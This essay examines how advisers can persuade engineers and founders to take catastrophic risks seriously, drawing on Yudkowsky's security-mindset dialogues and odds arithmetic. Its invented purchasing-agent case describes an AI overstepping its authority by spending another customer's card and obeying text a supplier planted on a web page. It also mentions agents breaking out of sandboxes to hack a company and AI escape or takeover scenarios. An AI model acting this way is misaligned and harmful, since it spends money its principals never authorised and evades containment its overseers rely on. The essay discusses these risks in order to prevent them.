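# Raising catastrophic risks with engineers and founders who dismiss them

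## The adviser, the builder and the risk that sounds like an edge case

People who build a technology and people who worry about it often disagree about failures that nobody has seen, that would take an unusual chain of events, and that would do very large harm that is hard to reverse. A possible failure of that size, up to human extinction, is usually called a catastrophic risk. The builder is the engineer, researcher or founder who makes the system and can decide how it works and when it ships. The adviser is whoever raises the concern, from inside or outside the organisation. Advisers can seldom order anything, so they have to persuade a builder who knows the system better than they do, has heard frightening stories before, and thinks this one is an edge case. An edge case is a rare input or situation, outside normal use, in which the system may do something nobody intended.

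*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents the problem as a fictional dialogue. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning. She worries that somebody will fool the drones into handing over money. When she told Mr. Topaz, the head of the project, he replied that of course the company won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. People at the company generally feel that security can wait until there is a prototype and a small pilot market, because any earlier plan would be guesswork about a system that doesn't exist yet. So Amber asks Coral, a computer security professional, to give Mr. Topaz a few tips.

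Topaz's reply is sincere, but it doesn't answer Amber's question. She wanted to know what the drones will do when somebody is trying to make them do something else, and he describes only what they will do when they work as designed.

### What Amber asks for

Amber's conditions for the visit are that Coral is not to be harsh or dwell on what Topaz is doing wrong, and that she should make it clear the problems aren't too serious. Amber sets these conditions because press stories about armies of evil drones have put Topaz off the subject, and she had some trouble convincing him that she wasn't another alarmist. Later she adds that she has enough political capital to get Coral a meeting with him, but that it won't last if Coral is rude. Political capital here means the limited goodwill and authority that an adviser can use to make unwelcome requests.

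Coral should also keep the opening of the conversation away from anything that sounds like a crazy edge case. Amber's example is the buffer overflow. A programmer forgets to check the length of an input, and an attacker sends a string so long that it spills past its allotted memory and overwrites the address of the code the computer will run next. Amber has come round to thinking that such scenarios matter, if only as early signs of likelier failures. Topaz finds them a bit silly. (To a security professional a buffer overflow is a routine way of breaking into a computer, which gives some idea of the distance between the two of them.)

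Coral also shouldn't open by explaining on a meta level why these cases aren't silly. Topaz would find it condescending to be told how to think, especially by an operating-systems specialist who has never built a drone or seen what makes one crash. A gentler tone would address the condescension but not his objection to her lack of experience.

Finally, Coral should start with safety measures that take little time or money and barely restrict Topaz's design choices. He won't react well if she tells him to start again in another programming language or to set up a board to review every code change, because he is afraid that competitors will reach the market first.

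Coral responds to all this with silence three times. When she does object, she says that Topaz's chances are too poor for a few polite tips to change them, and that advice easy enough to please him would leave the drones insecure.

Taken singly, though, Amber's requests are sensible guesses about how a particular man will react. But if Coral obeys them all, she can neither mention the edge case nor explain why edge cases matter, which leaves her very little to say about a danger that consists of edge cases. Amber also asks her to be polite and to make the problems sound not too serious, probably without noticing that these are different requests. Coral can be polite about a serious problem, but she can't call it minor without misreporting what she believes.

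### Why engineers ignore most edge cases

Topaz has good reason to be impatient. The Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* lists three things that must happen before a user meets a fault: a developer makes a coding mistake, the user supplies an input that triggers it, and the unintended behaviour travels far enough through the system to have a visible effect. Many mistakes never get that far. An engineer who chased every one would never ship anything, and would have less time to fix the faults that customers hit every day. Coral concedes that fixing bugs as they show up is "not even the wrong decision" for a product that stays off the Internet, has few users, handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone.

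A builder's attention is also limited. Yudkowsky borrowed the term "security mindset" from the security writer Bruce Schneier. In a comment on Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008), someone signing as Emmett Shear wrote that he had founded a company and was responsible for both building and security. He said he couldn't do both on the same day, and that trying to gave him a headache and never worked. If that is typical, a builder who dismisses an edge case in the middle of a build may be protecting the frame of mind that lets him build.

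Fixing bugs as they appear works only if failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to catch. Coral asks Amber whether the drones carry so little cash in a day that the company could reimburse every customer if it lost it all. She also asks whether the drones print receipts that somebody reconciles by hand each day, so that the company would notice a problem before it was too late. Amber answers "Nope!" to these questions.

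Some readers thought Coral too strict. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked why the lax security of most software was a mistake. Banks lose a certain amount to fraud each year, reimburse the victims and carry on. A hundredfold rise would ruin them, but they think it unlikely. Another reader brought up PayPal, whose founders had no idea at the start that fraud would be their problem and who succeeded largely by becoming good at fighting it. These are fair examples, and they show that a company can begin much as Topaz did and still succeed. They also more or less pass Coral's test, because the losses came a little at a time and the firms could count them and pay, but for that reason they don't help with a failure that destroys everything the first time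 it happens.

### Rare by accident, easy to find by search

Rarity is also a poor guide to risk when something is searching for the rare case. The companion dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), shows this with a calculation. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input per session. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of these make the program do something its designer didn't intend.

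That is an enormous number of bad inputs, but it is only one in 10^2300 of the total. If the program received a billion random inputs a second, the average wait for a bad one would be about 10^2291 seconds. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so the risk of triggering the fault by accident is negligible. But an adversary who understands the program can work out where the weakness is and write an input that reaches it, however rare such inputs are.

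The 10^100 is a supposition, and real software can be far worse. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) reported crashing between 25 and 33 per cent of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tested. The experiments began after one of the researchers logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain put spurious characters into his commands. This work founded "fuzz testing", the practice of throwing random input at programs to see what breaks. Random use therefore does find bad inputs when there are enough of them, even without an adversary.

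Builders then fix the faults that random use exposes, which makes a program's record misleading. Coral describes companies that fix every bug that crashes the system in ordinary testing, using methods adequate for such bugs, and then ship. The faults that remain are mostly those that ordinary testing doesn't reach. A year without failures is decent evidence that accidents are rare, but almost no evidence about what a deliberate search would find, because the program would have had the same year whether or not the 10^100 bad inputs were there.

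A real case involving bank cards is uncomfortably close to that of Topaz's drones. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machines checked the PIN against the strip. Nobody at the bank had programmed the machines to give money to just anyone, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught the trick to others, there were at least two criminal trials, and the bank had to move to fully online checking. Normal use could have gone on for decades without exposing the flaw, because no honest customer would present a card with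 his own PIN and a stranger's account number.

Anderson and Needham's title comes from the contrast between a computer that fails by bad luck, which they call Murphy's, and one that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, said he had used the phrase ever since. Yudkowsky's correction is that the malice isn't essential, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. The drones' own pricing software could do this if the company tuned it hard for profit and some loophole happened to be profitable.

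Engineers can also misjudge a rare event when nothing is searching for it. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on critical embedded systems, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll warns that designers will call a failure mode "not credible" when its real probability is far higher than the requirements allow.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Schneier gives the standard account of the security mindset, which he says involves thinking about how to make things fail, whereas good engineering involves thinking about how to make them work. His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address written on the card.

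Engineers in the comments objected that good engineers think about failure constantly, and one gave the example of choosing a bolt weak enough to snap before an expensive casting does. Another commenter tried to reconcile the two sides by saying that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as those caused by loads, floods and lightning, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that the engineer is often the better person to listen to, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more common than malicious ones. An adviser who assumes that the builder never thinks about failure will usually be wrong, and the builder will recognize the mistake.

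Yudkowsky divides Schneier's idea into two parts, and says the division is his own. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks on a system and blocking each one. The harder part, which is the one he cares about, is questioning the assumptions behind a claim of safety. He uses "security mindset" for the two together.

A file of users' passwords shows the difference. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why not use seven keys in seven places, and Amber senses that this is silly but can't say why. It's silly because the seven obstacles aren't independent. Someone who can read the file and the first key off the disk can probably read the other six. And however many keys there are, the computer can still reconstruct the passwords,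 so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so.

The better solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled string that is easy to calculate from the password and impractical to turn back into it. At login the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the two strings. A thief who copies the file gets nothing that the system will accept as a password. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, but the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read it.

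She then suggests writing the remaining assumptions down in neutral terms. For example, "Nobody can guess the password", which only states a hope, can be replaced with two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random pick from about 10^15 possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, an attacker has roughly one chance in a thousand of succeeding. The second claim can be broken down further. If the system enforces a one-second wait between attempts, and the attacker keeps going for less than a month over fewer than 300,000 connections at once, the total stays below about 0.8 trillion tries. These figures are useful because a builder can dispute any of them.

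The LessWrong wiki entry *Security Mindset* (abramdemski, 2022) summarises the aim as a positive argument for safety that makes few assumptions, all very certain, and guarantees something worth having. This is different from finding and patching holes, which could go on forever.

People disagree about how far this can be taught. Yudkowsky suspects that many people will never manage the harder half. Schneier also thinks a mindset is harder to teach than a technical field, but his essay is about a University of Washington course that tried to teach one by having students write security reviews of traffic lights and pill boxes. In the LessWrong comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a critic complained that it gave little support for its claim that the ability is innate, and a commenter defending the dialogue agreed. Even if the mindset can be taught, the course took a university term, much longer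 than the one meeting Amber is asking for.

### Object level and meta level

Amber asks Coral to stay off the meta level. A meta-level argument is about how the other person reasons, for instance that he is biased or lacks a skill. Telling Topaz that he only ever imagines his drones working as he intends is a meta-level argument, and it is close to what Coral says about him behind his back. An object-level argument is about the system itself, such as what it does, how it fails or what a test shows. For example, Coral could tell Topaz that a seller can forge a price list and get the drone to pay ten times over.

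Keeping to the object level is hard, because people can accept the same fact about a system and disagree about what follows. Yudkowsky gives an example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid who was told beforehand that this might happen would say that it was unlikely and that she had more urgent things to do. Somebody with security mindset would notice that she had been assuming the replies went nowhere, and that the assumption was false. Yudkowsky writes that the deeper skill concerns "your own reasoning processes and not just object-level systems and attackers". An adviser who wants the builder to react in the second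 way is therefore constantly tempted to start talking about the builder's mind.

A vivid argument about a specific risk can also fail. Another commenter on Schneier's essay recalled working for a firm that controlled the heating of public buildings through a modem with no password. He warned his boss that a caller could blow up a school by disabling the alarms on its boiler, shutting off the pressure valves and starting it up. He kept nagging, but nothing changed until the release of *WarGames*, a film in which youngsters dial into a military computer by accident. The boss then had the modem kept off. This is only one man's recollection.

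### From merchant drones to AI

The drones stand in for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system with the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky twice steps out of character in the companion dialogue to say that his real concern is AGI and the problem of getting it to do what its makers intend. In one aside, he reports an actual conversation about how to measure the rate at which an AI system improved itself, so that it wouldn't get far ahead of its makers overnight. The other person thought such a fast gain was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. The makers should build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, and then it wouldn't matter whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He was trying to remove an assumption, as with the password file, but the other person thought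 he was arguing about an improbable event.

Topaz also worries that somebody less scrupulous will get there first, a concern AI developers often voice. One commenter on LessWrong said that everything in the dialogue applies directly if you replace the drone company with "AGI research lab".

The substitution is less straightforward than that. We already know that thieves exist and that they want the money in a cash machine. In the AI case, much of the dangerous search would have to come from the system itself. A builder can accept the whole calculation about inputs and still doubt that his system will look for harmful ways to reach its goal. Computer security can't settle that doubt, because it is about how AI systems behave.

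### A founder and her agent

In an invented case, a founder sells an AI agent that does the purchasing for small restaurants and shops. So far it has only drafted orders, and customers have approved each one. In the next release it will hold the customers' logins and payment cards, spend up to £5,000 a month for each of them, and run for weeks without anyone's approval. Six hundred businesses have signed up. In a three-month pilot with forty customers, the agent drafted 9,000 orders. Eleven were wrong, and the company refunded them all.

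The adviser, an engineer she knows and respects, is afraid that the agent will act beyond its authority and do so everywhere at once. If a card is declined while the agent is trying to keep a kitchen stocked, it might try another card from the store of credentials that belongs to a different restaurant. Or it might sign a credit agreement because a supplier offers better prices to buyers who do. This could happen without a thief, simply because the system tries one route after another towards its goal. A dishonest supplier could also cause it by planting text on a web page for the agent to read as an instruction. The pilot provides little evidence about these risks, because a person checked the agent's spending all 9,000 times before any money moved. The six hundred copies also run on the same model, so if one finds such a route, the others may find it in the same week.

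The answers to Coral's two questions are bad here. If the agents emptied every allowance in a day, the bill would be £3 million, and the company has £1.2 million in the bank. Customers see a statement once a month. That loss would ruin the company and some of its customers, but it would be far less severe than human extinction. The adviser has larger fears about what such agents will do when people trust them with more than buying groceries, and he isn't sure whether to mention them.

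The founder has heard a version of this before. She says that of course the agent has instructions to spend only on what the customer has authorised, and that the pilot went well. To her, the story about the other restaurant's card is the sort of thing people post online to frighten each other. A competitor launches in November, and she can give him half an hour on Thursday.

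## Deciding whether the conversation is worth having

The adviser has to decide whether to use the half hour the founder has offered him on Thursday. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral sees no point in talking to Topaz. Amber begs her not to give up, because even raising the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable to the people who need the drones. Coral answers that nobody can raise it like that, because good advice multiplies the odds of success, and if the odds are bad enough they stay close to zero.

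### Five times almost nothing

Odds against a project compare its chance of failure with its chance of success, so a 15 per cent chance of success means odds of 85 to 15 against. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. She imagines a visit in which she is very polite, never sounds as if she knows something he doesn't, and still manages to explain a few tips. She guesses that this would make his chances five times better, which brings the odds against him down to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success goes from 0.0001 per cent to 0.0005 per cent, and Coral rounds both to 0.0.

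The same visit would do far more for a project that started with a better chance of success. If that chance is p before the visit, multiplying the odds by five raises it to 5p / (1 + 4p).

| Chance before | Odds against, before | Odds against, after | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 to 1 | 200,000 to 1 | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
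| 15% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 0.11 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 | 98% | 8 |

The gain in probability is largest for a project that starts at about 31 per cent and ends at 69. It shrinks for projects that start closer to 0 or 100 per cent, which produces the S-shaped "logistic" curve of the dialogue's title. Coral says she would happily look for improvements in a project with a 15 per cent chance, and talks of getting it to 30 or 80 per cent, which would mean improving the odds 2.4-fold or 23-fold. She would have to improve Topaz's odds about 111,000-fold to get him to Amber's 10 per cent.

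Coral doesn't explain why advice should multiply the odds, but it's easy to construct a case where it roughly does. Suppose the drones are secure only if the company gets ten separate things right, and Topaz has a one-in-four chance with each. His chance of getting all ten right is about one in a million. If Coral's tips completely fix one of the ten, his chance rises fourfold, to about one in 262,000, and he still has nine problems he doesn't know about.

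However, the ten problems probably all arise because Topaz doesn't ask how his drones could fail. If somebody changed that, and each then had a 90 per cent chance of going right, the project's chance of success would be 35 per cent. So the calculation is a good argument against giving Topaz a few tips while his mind is unchanged, but a much weaker one against trying to change his mind or getting him to hire people who would ask how the drones could fail.

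Coral thinks that people who don't imagine failures without prompting can't do security or hire for it. Her argument about hiring draws on the "Design Paradox" of the startup investor Paul Graham: people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most heads of big companies lack it, so they can't tell whom to hire. Coral worries that a builder without security mindset would likewise hire somebody who merely talks a lot about risk.

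She also doesn't mention how much is at stake. If a failure would kill eight billion people, an extra four chances in a million of avoiding it are worth 32,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot for one meeting. That figure depends on a probability far too small to estimate, and it assumes that no other project would cause the same disaster anyway. It also doesn't answer Coral's point that people have to triage their efforts. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would do about 80,000 times as much good at an equally dangerous project with a 15 per cent chance of avoiding failure, if such a project exists and would let her in.

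### How sure the adviser has to be

Coral has never met Topaz, and she admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. She still calls her quick judgement "a hell of a good guess". It may well be, but her conclusion requires much more than a good guess.

Suppose an adviser is 90 per cent sure that a project is as hopeless as Coral believes, and gives the other 10 per cent to the possibility that it has a 15 per cent chance of success. A fivefold improvement is worth almost nothing if the project is hopeless and 32 points if it isn't. The expected gain is therefore a tenth of 32, or about 3 percentage points. (It's tempting to average the two starting points first, which gives 1.5 per cent, and then multiply the odds. This gives a gain of 5.6 points, which is too high. The adviser has to work out the gain for each possibility and then average the gains.)

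An adviser who is 97 per cent sure that the project is hopeless can still expect to add about one point. For the expected gain to be as tiny as in Coral's example, the chance that she has misjudged Topaz would have to be well below one in 80,000. It would be odd to be that sure about a stranger she knows only from somebody else's description.

The fivefold improvement is a generous assumption, especially for half an hour with somebody who has already heard the story and thinks it silly. If the meeting improves the odds by only a fifth, a project at 15 per cent rises to 17.5 per cent. An adviser who gives that case a 10 per cent weight should expect to gain a quarter of a percentage point. This may be enough to justify a meeting when the possible harm is very large, but it is a poor reason to spend a year on one builder.

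A meeting can also make things worse. If a clumsy meeting halves the odds of success, a project with a 15 per cent chance of succeeding falls to 8 per cent, and one with a 50 per cent chance falls to 33 per cent. Bad advice can do little damage to a hopeless project's chances. It does the most damage to the projects that good advice would help most, so an adviser has more reason to prepare when the builder is promising.

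On the other hand, the adviser learns things about the founder in the first meeting that he couldn't work out at home. If she asks one good question about how the agent chooses a payment card, the adviser will have learned that she isn't Topaz. He can still give up after the meeting.

### The objections to a million to one

In a long LessWrong comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a critic agreed with the main thesis but challenged Coral's estimate, asking whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. The critic would have more trust in someone who spent much more time considering that their whole model might be wrong, and pointed out that this self-doubt is a large part of security mindset.

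The critic's counter-example was PayPal's late start against fraud under its co-founder Max Levchin. In a retrospective that supports this, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital counts the fight against fraud among the early crises without which today's PayPal wouldn't exist, and says some of the resulting security innovations are still in use.

PayPal survived, and companies that fraud destroyed seldom get retrospectives, so the case is no evidence that founders usually learn in time. But even one good counter-example would count against a claim as extreme as a million to one. It is harder to tell whether PayPal is a good counter-example. The critic asked Yudkowsky whether he thought Levchin had security mindset. If Levchin did, PayPal is more like a company with Coral among its founders than like Topaz's.

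Another reader described a large manufacturer of medical equipment that decided security had become more important and made one of its development managers chief of security. He hired consultants, took training courses and attended hackers' conferences such as DEF CON. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire real security people. If the account is accurate, the company got round the Design Paradox by giving somebody it already trusted time to learn. The same reader knew of a second big company that tried this, but its security staff got fed up with their lack of political capital and left. These are anecdotes from one anonymous person, but one success in two attempts is far better than million-to-one odds.

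The critic used Yudkowsky's own past to argue against the idea that a security mindset is innate. Yudkowsky started his institute to build a self-improving AI, without regard for safety, and only saw the danger later. If people are born with the mindset, he can't have it. The critic meant this as a reduction to absurdity, but it's also an example of a builder who changed his mind and became perhaps the best-known person warning about the risk.

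A defender of the dialogue, who had discussed it with Yudkowsky before it came out, replied at length. The defender said Yudkowsky had only meant to raise the hypothesis that not everyone can learn to think like Schneier. The defender also thought the critic was wrong to call these counter-arguments obvious and expect Yudkowsky to have answered them in the dialogue, because different readers find different objections obvious and an author who answers them all will bore everybody. The reply contained no defence of the million-to-one figure.

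The two sides came closest to agreement over Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in isolated compartments. The critic raised it against Coral's claim that every part of a secure system has to be robust, because with good isolation most of the burden falls on the layer that keeps the compartments apart. Another commenter answered that Qubes could work only because its leaders were brilliant security people who had made security a main goal from the start and had "infinite internal political capital". The critic agreed. So Coral may be wrong about how much of a system must be robust and still be right that somebody with authority has to want security from the beginning.

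The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's tone, comparing him to a militant vegan and saying that posts like his plausibly made it harder for others to talk to AI developers about safety. The critic knew of no social science on the question and was going by personal impression. The defender replied that Yudkowsky and others had thought about the possible harm beforehand. Whoever is right, the odds calculation covers only the project in question. It leaves out the possibility that a builder who feels insulted may refuse to see the next adviser, who might have done better.

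### Buying a month

The value of a conversation also depends on when it happens. In *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, described one especially important moment. He expected that at least one AI project would eventually have a system that might be able to escape and take over large parts of the world, and would have to decide whether to deploy or enlarge it or do more safety research first. He thought most people making the decision would know or care too little about the danger. Somebody would say that the old worries were about different designs, or that they had already taken care of safety.

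Kokotajlo wanted that conversation to end with a decision to slow down for a while and study the risks. He guessed that a month's delay at that point would increase total safety and policy work, weighted by quality, by 10 per cent. More serious people would be paying attention by then, and they would have better evidence about what such an AI is like.

He doesn't derive the 10 per cent, and it isn't clear how extra work turns into extra safety. If 10 per cent more work improved the odds of a good outcome by 10 per cent, the month would raise a 15 per cent chance of a good outcome to 16.3 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to 52.4 per cent. These gains are small compared with Coral's fivefold improvement, but they would be enormously valuable if the alternative were human extinction. Research doesn't progress that smoothly, though. The researchers might learn nothing in a month, or they might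 find the one fault that mattered.

Since the important conversation might be short, Kokotajlo proposed preparing for it years ahead. People who worry about AI risk would find like-minded insiders who might be present. They would list known safety problems and strategies, so that an insider could check a colleague's reasons for thinking the system safe. They would rewrite the main arguments for sceptical and impatient AI researchers instead of for friends and LessWrong readers. They would also help insiders practise. Shy insiders could get coaching, and those who came across as arrogant or paranoid could hear this from a friend first. Kokotajlo had seen universities hold mock dissertation defences and thought role-play might work here too. Most of this preparation requires few resources, and much of it would be useful even to people who don't yet know any insiders.

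A commenter thought it might be better to plan for worlds in which things never got that bad, which is close to Coral's view about triage. Kokotajlo replied that his scenario seemed to him the most likely one. He also thought it was not completely hopeless, because with an extra month the project might find a solution, or at least a convincing argument for taking another month. In the easier worlds, he argued, safety was already part of mainstream research, so extra effort would achieve less. In terms of the table, the commenter was recommending projects near 90 per cent, while Kokotajlo thought his was nearer 15.

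The strongest objection under the post concerned competitors. Some system may be safe if its makers use it carefully, and a developer with a good technological lead has time to be careful. But if the developer spends too long studying the risks, rivals catch up, and a successful plea for delay will have used up the lead that made care possible. Kokotajlo partly conceded this. He said he had meant his month as an average over various possibilities, that any delay might be wrong in some situations, and that he should have expressed a more nuanced position instead of saying the conversation ought to end in one particular way.

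This objection is serious when the first project to finish decides the outcome for everybody. It is much weaker for the founder with the purchasing agent. She may lose customers if her competitor launches in November, but that launch won't make her own agents any more likely to use the wrong restaurant's card. If she fixes that fault and ships in December, her customers are better off whatever the competitor does.

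The same commenter raised a more basic difficulty, that the adviser may be wrong. People came to fear AI because of particular arguments, and if those arguments don't apply to a new design, someone who still insists on fearing it has decided on the conclusion in advance. Kokotajlo argued from past experience. For example, people had proposed "Oracle AI", a system that would only answer questions, because they thought it would be safe, and others later found dangers in it. He also kept coming across new ways for AI designs to fail.

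His induction is some reason to look again at a design that seems safe. But the examples are all designs in which somebody looked for danger and believed they had found it, and most of the dangers were theoretical. Without a count of the designs that people examined and cleared, it's hard to say how often a second look finds a danger. The commenter acknowledged this, having never found a satisfying defence of the claim, and added that high stakes sometimes make it better to act quickly. An adviser who can't name a way for this particular system to fail should probably ask for time to examine it rather than ask the builder not to ship.

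### When the builder believes only half of the warning

The builder may ignore the adviser or take offence, but a worse result is that he believes only part of the warning and responds by building faster. A warning about a powerful technology contains two claims, that the technology will be powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. A builder who accepts only the first has a strong reason to build it before anyone else does.

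Topaz already thinks this way. When Amber offers Topaz's worry about less scrupulous competitors as proof that he can worry about things, Coral answers that monkeys who fear that other monkeys will reach the bananas first are far more common than monkeys who worry about the bananas. Once Amber understands how bad the situation is, she reasons similarly and concludes that she should persuade the investors she knows to fund a safer, even better-funded rival drone project. Coral's warning has not stopped Topaz, and it may have led to a second company.

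Uncomfortably, several leading AI companies were founded by people who worried about AI's risks. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview for LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it was founded because AI's effects might rival those of the industrial revolution and it wasn't confident that things would go well. It argued that serious safety research needs access to the most advanced systems.

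In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was needling an opponent, and he has first-hand knowledge only of OpenAI. The earlier statements are better evidence because they date from close to the time and come from people with less reason to tease anybody. They show that people who took the risk seriously went on to build AI, but not that the warnings were necessary for anyone to build it. Google had money, researchers and commercial reasons, and the email to Musk treats the arrival of AI as a given. The warnings may have affected who built AI and how soon more than whether anyone built it.

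Defenders of these companies can also fairly reply that founders who worry about safety pay for safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, as a step towards making systems do what people want. Anthropic has done a good deal of research on what happens inside its models. An indifferent company might have done neither. But training on human judgements also did much to make chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money and more competitors into the field. And in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, then dissolved the team less than a year later. It's hard to say whether the worried founders left the world safer than their unworried competitors would have.

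Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had funded AI safety work for years, is married to Anthropic's president and so had seen the worried builder's point of view up close. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), he was wary of general messages about how important and powerful AI would become, because they might lead people to race to build it. He preferred to explain why such systems could be hard to control and why a system that looked safe might not be. His advice implies that an adviser should describe specific risks instead of emphasizing how powerful a system is. Saying "This agent could run a whole industry" mostly advertises the agent, while saying "This agent can reach six hundred sets of payment cards, and nothing stops it from using the wrong one" gives the builder a problem to fix.

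The danger of starting a race is greatest with people who could enter the field but haven't, such as investors, ambitious engineers and governments. A founder who is weeks from shipping has already entered, and she knows her product's capabilities better than the adviser does.

### Whether to speak

An adviser can usually decide by answering four questions before he asks for the meeting.

1. Can this builder still change something that would make the failure less likely or less harmful? If she can't, he should find the person who can.
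2. Is he practically certain that she won't listen? Ninety per cent isn't enough when the harm could be very large and the meeting is short.
3. What would she do if she believed that the technology was powerful and forgot the rest? If she might start a project or speed one up, he should talk only about the specific failure, or keep quiet.
4. What would a bad meeting cost, including to other people who may need to speak to her later? If somebody else could do it better, or he could do it better after a week's preparation, he should wait, provided the decision will wait too.

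The founder controls the release, and nothing she has said suggests she can't be persuaded. She is already building the agent, so describing how it might go wrong is unlikely to start a race. Suppose he thinks the new version has a 25 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a serious breach of its authority, and that half an hour with her would improve the odds by half, raising that chance to 33 per cent. If a typical breach cost £300,000, a tenth of the worst case, the meeting would save an expected £25,000. He could be wrong about each of these figures by a factor of five and still have good reason to meet her on Thursday.

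## Finding out why the builder dismisses the risk

The adviser knows the founder finds his story about the wrong restaurant's card far-fetched, but he doesn't know why. Her real reason might be one she has already given him, such as the agent's instructions or the competitor's launch in November, or one she hasn't mentioned. If he guesses wrong, he'll spend Thursday's half hour answering an objection she doesn't hold.

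### Six beliefs behind one dismissal

Some builders think the dangerous capability is a long way off. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He expects gradual progress in many fields, so he doesn't think an AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear. An adviser who hears this argument can ask what the system would have to do to cause the harm, and whether it can do that yet. Reasonable people can disagree for years about the answers when the harm is human extinction, but a purchasing agent only has to try a second card to spend the wrong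 customer's money.

Other builders think of the system as a tool that follows instructions. In TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, a Polish report from earlier in the year, LeCun calls AI another set of tools for making people more effective, no different in kind from earlier technological revolutions. He took a similar view after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, for being leaky and horribly designed, and said such incidents were totally preventable.

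Topaz assumed that his drones would behave. LeCun accepts that the agents broke in, and he has a diagnosis and a remedy. But his diagnosis shouldn't reassure a founder who relies on instructions. If agents can break into another company while doing exactly what somebody asked, asking for the right thing isn't enough to keep her safe. She also needs a barrier that holds when the agent carries out her instructions in a way she didn't expect.

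Many builders expect to fix problems as they appear. In Seoul LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Aviation did become very safe, partly because investigators learned from crashes. But crashes are hard to miss, and the rest of the industry survives to learn from them. The adviser needs to know whether the same would be true of the builder's failures, which is why Coral asked the two questions about the drones.

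A builder may also take AI's dangers seriously but think they come from people. One respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Arguing about whether people or the AI itself is the greater danger is usually a waste of time, because the same measure often helps with both. If the founder's agent can't access another restaurant's card, it can't spend that restaurant's money, whether or not a dishonest supplier has tricked it.

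Other builders accept the whole warning but go ahead because they believe a competitor will build the system anyway. Another of Field's respondents complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, thinks this belief helps to explain the Hugging Face incident. In an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he gave "The Chinese must surely be doing it" as one of the reasons AI companies run reckless experiments, and added that the Chinese are in fact more measured. More evidence about the system won't change the mind of a builder who thinks like this, because she already accepts the warning. The question to settle with her is how much she would really lose by delaying.

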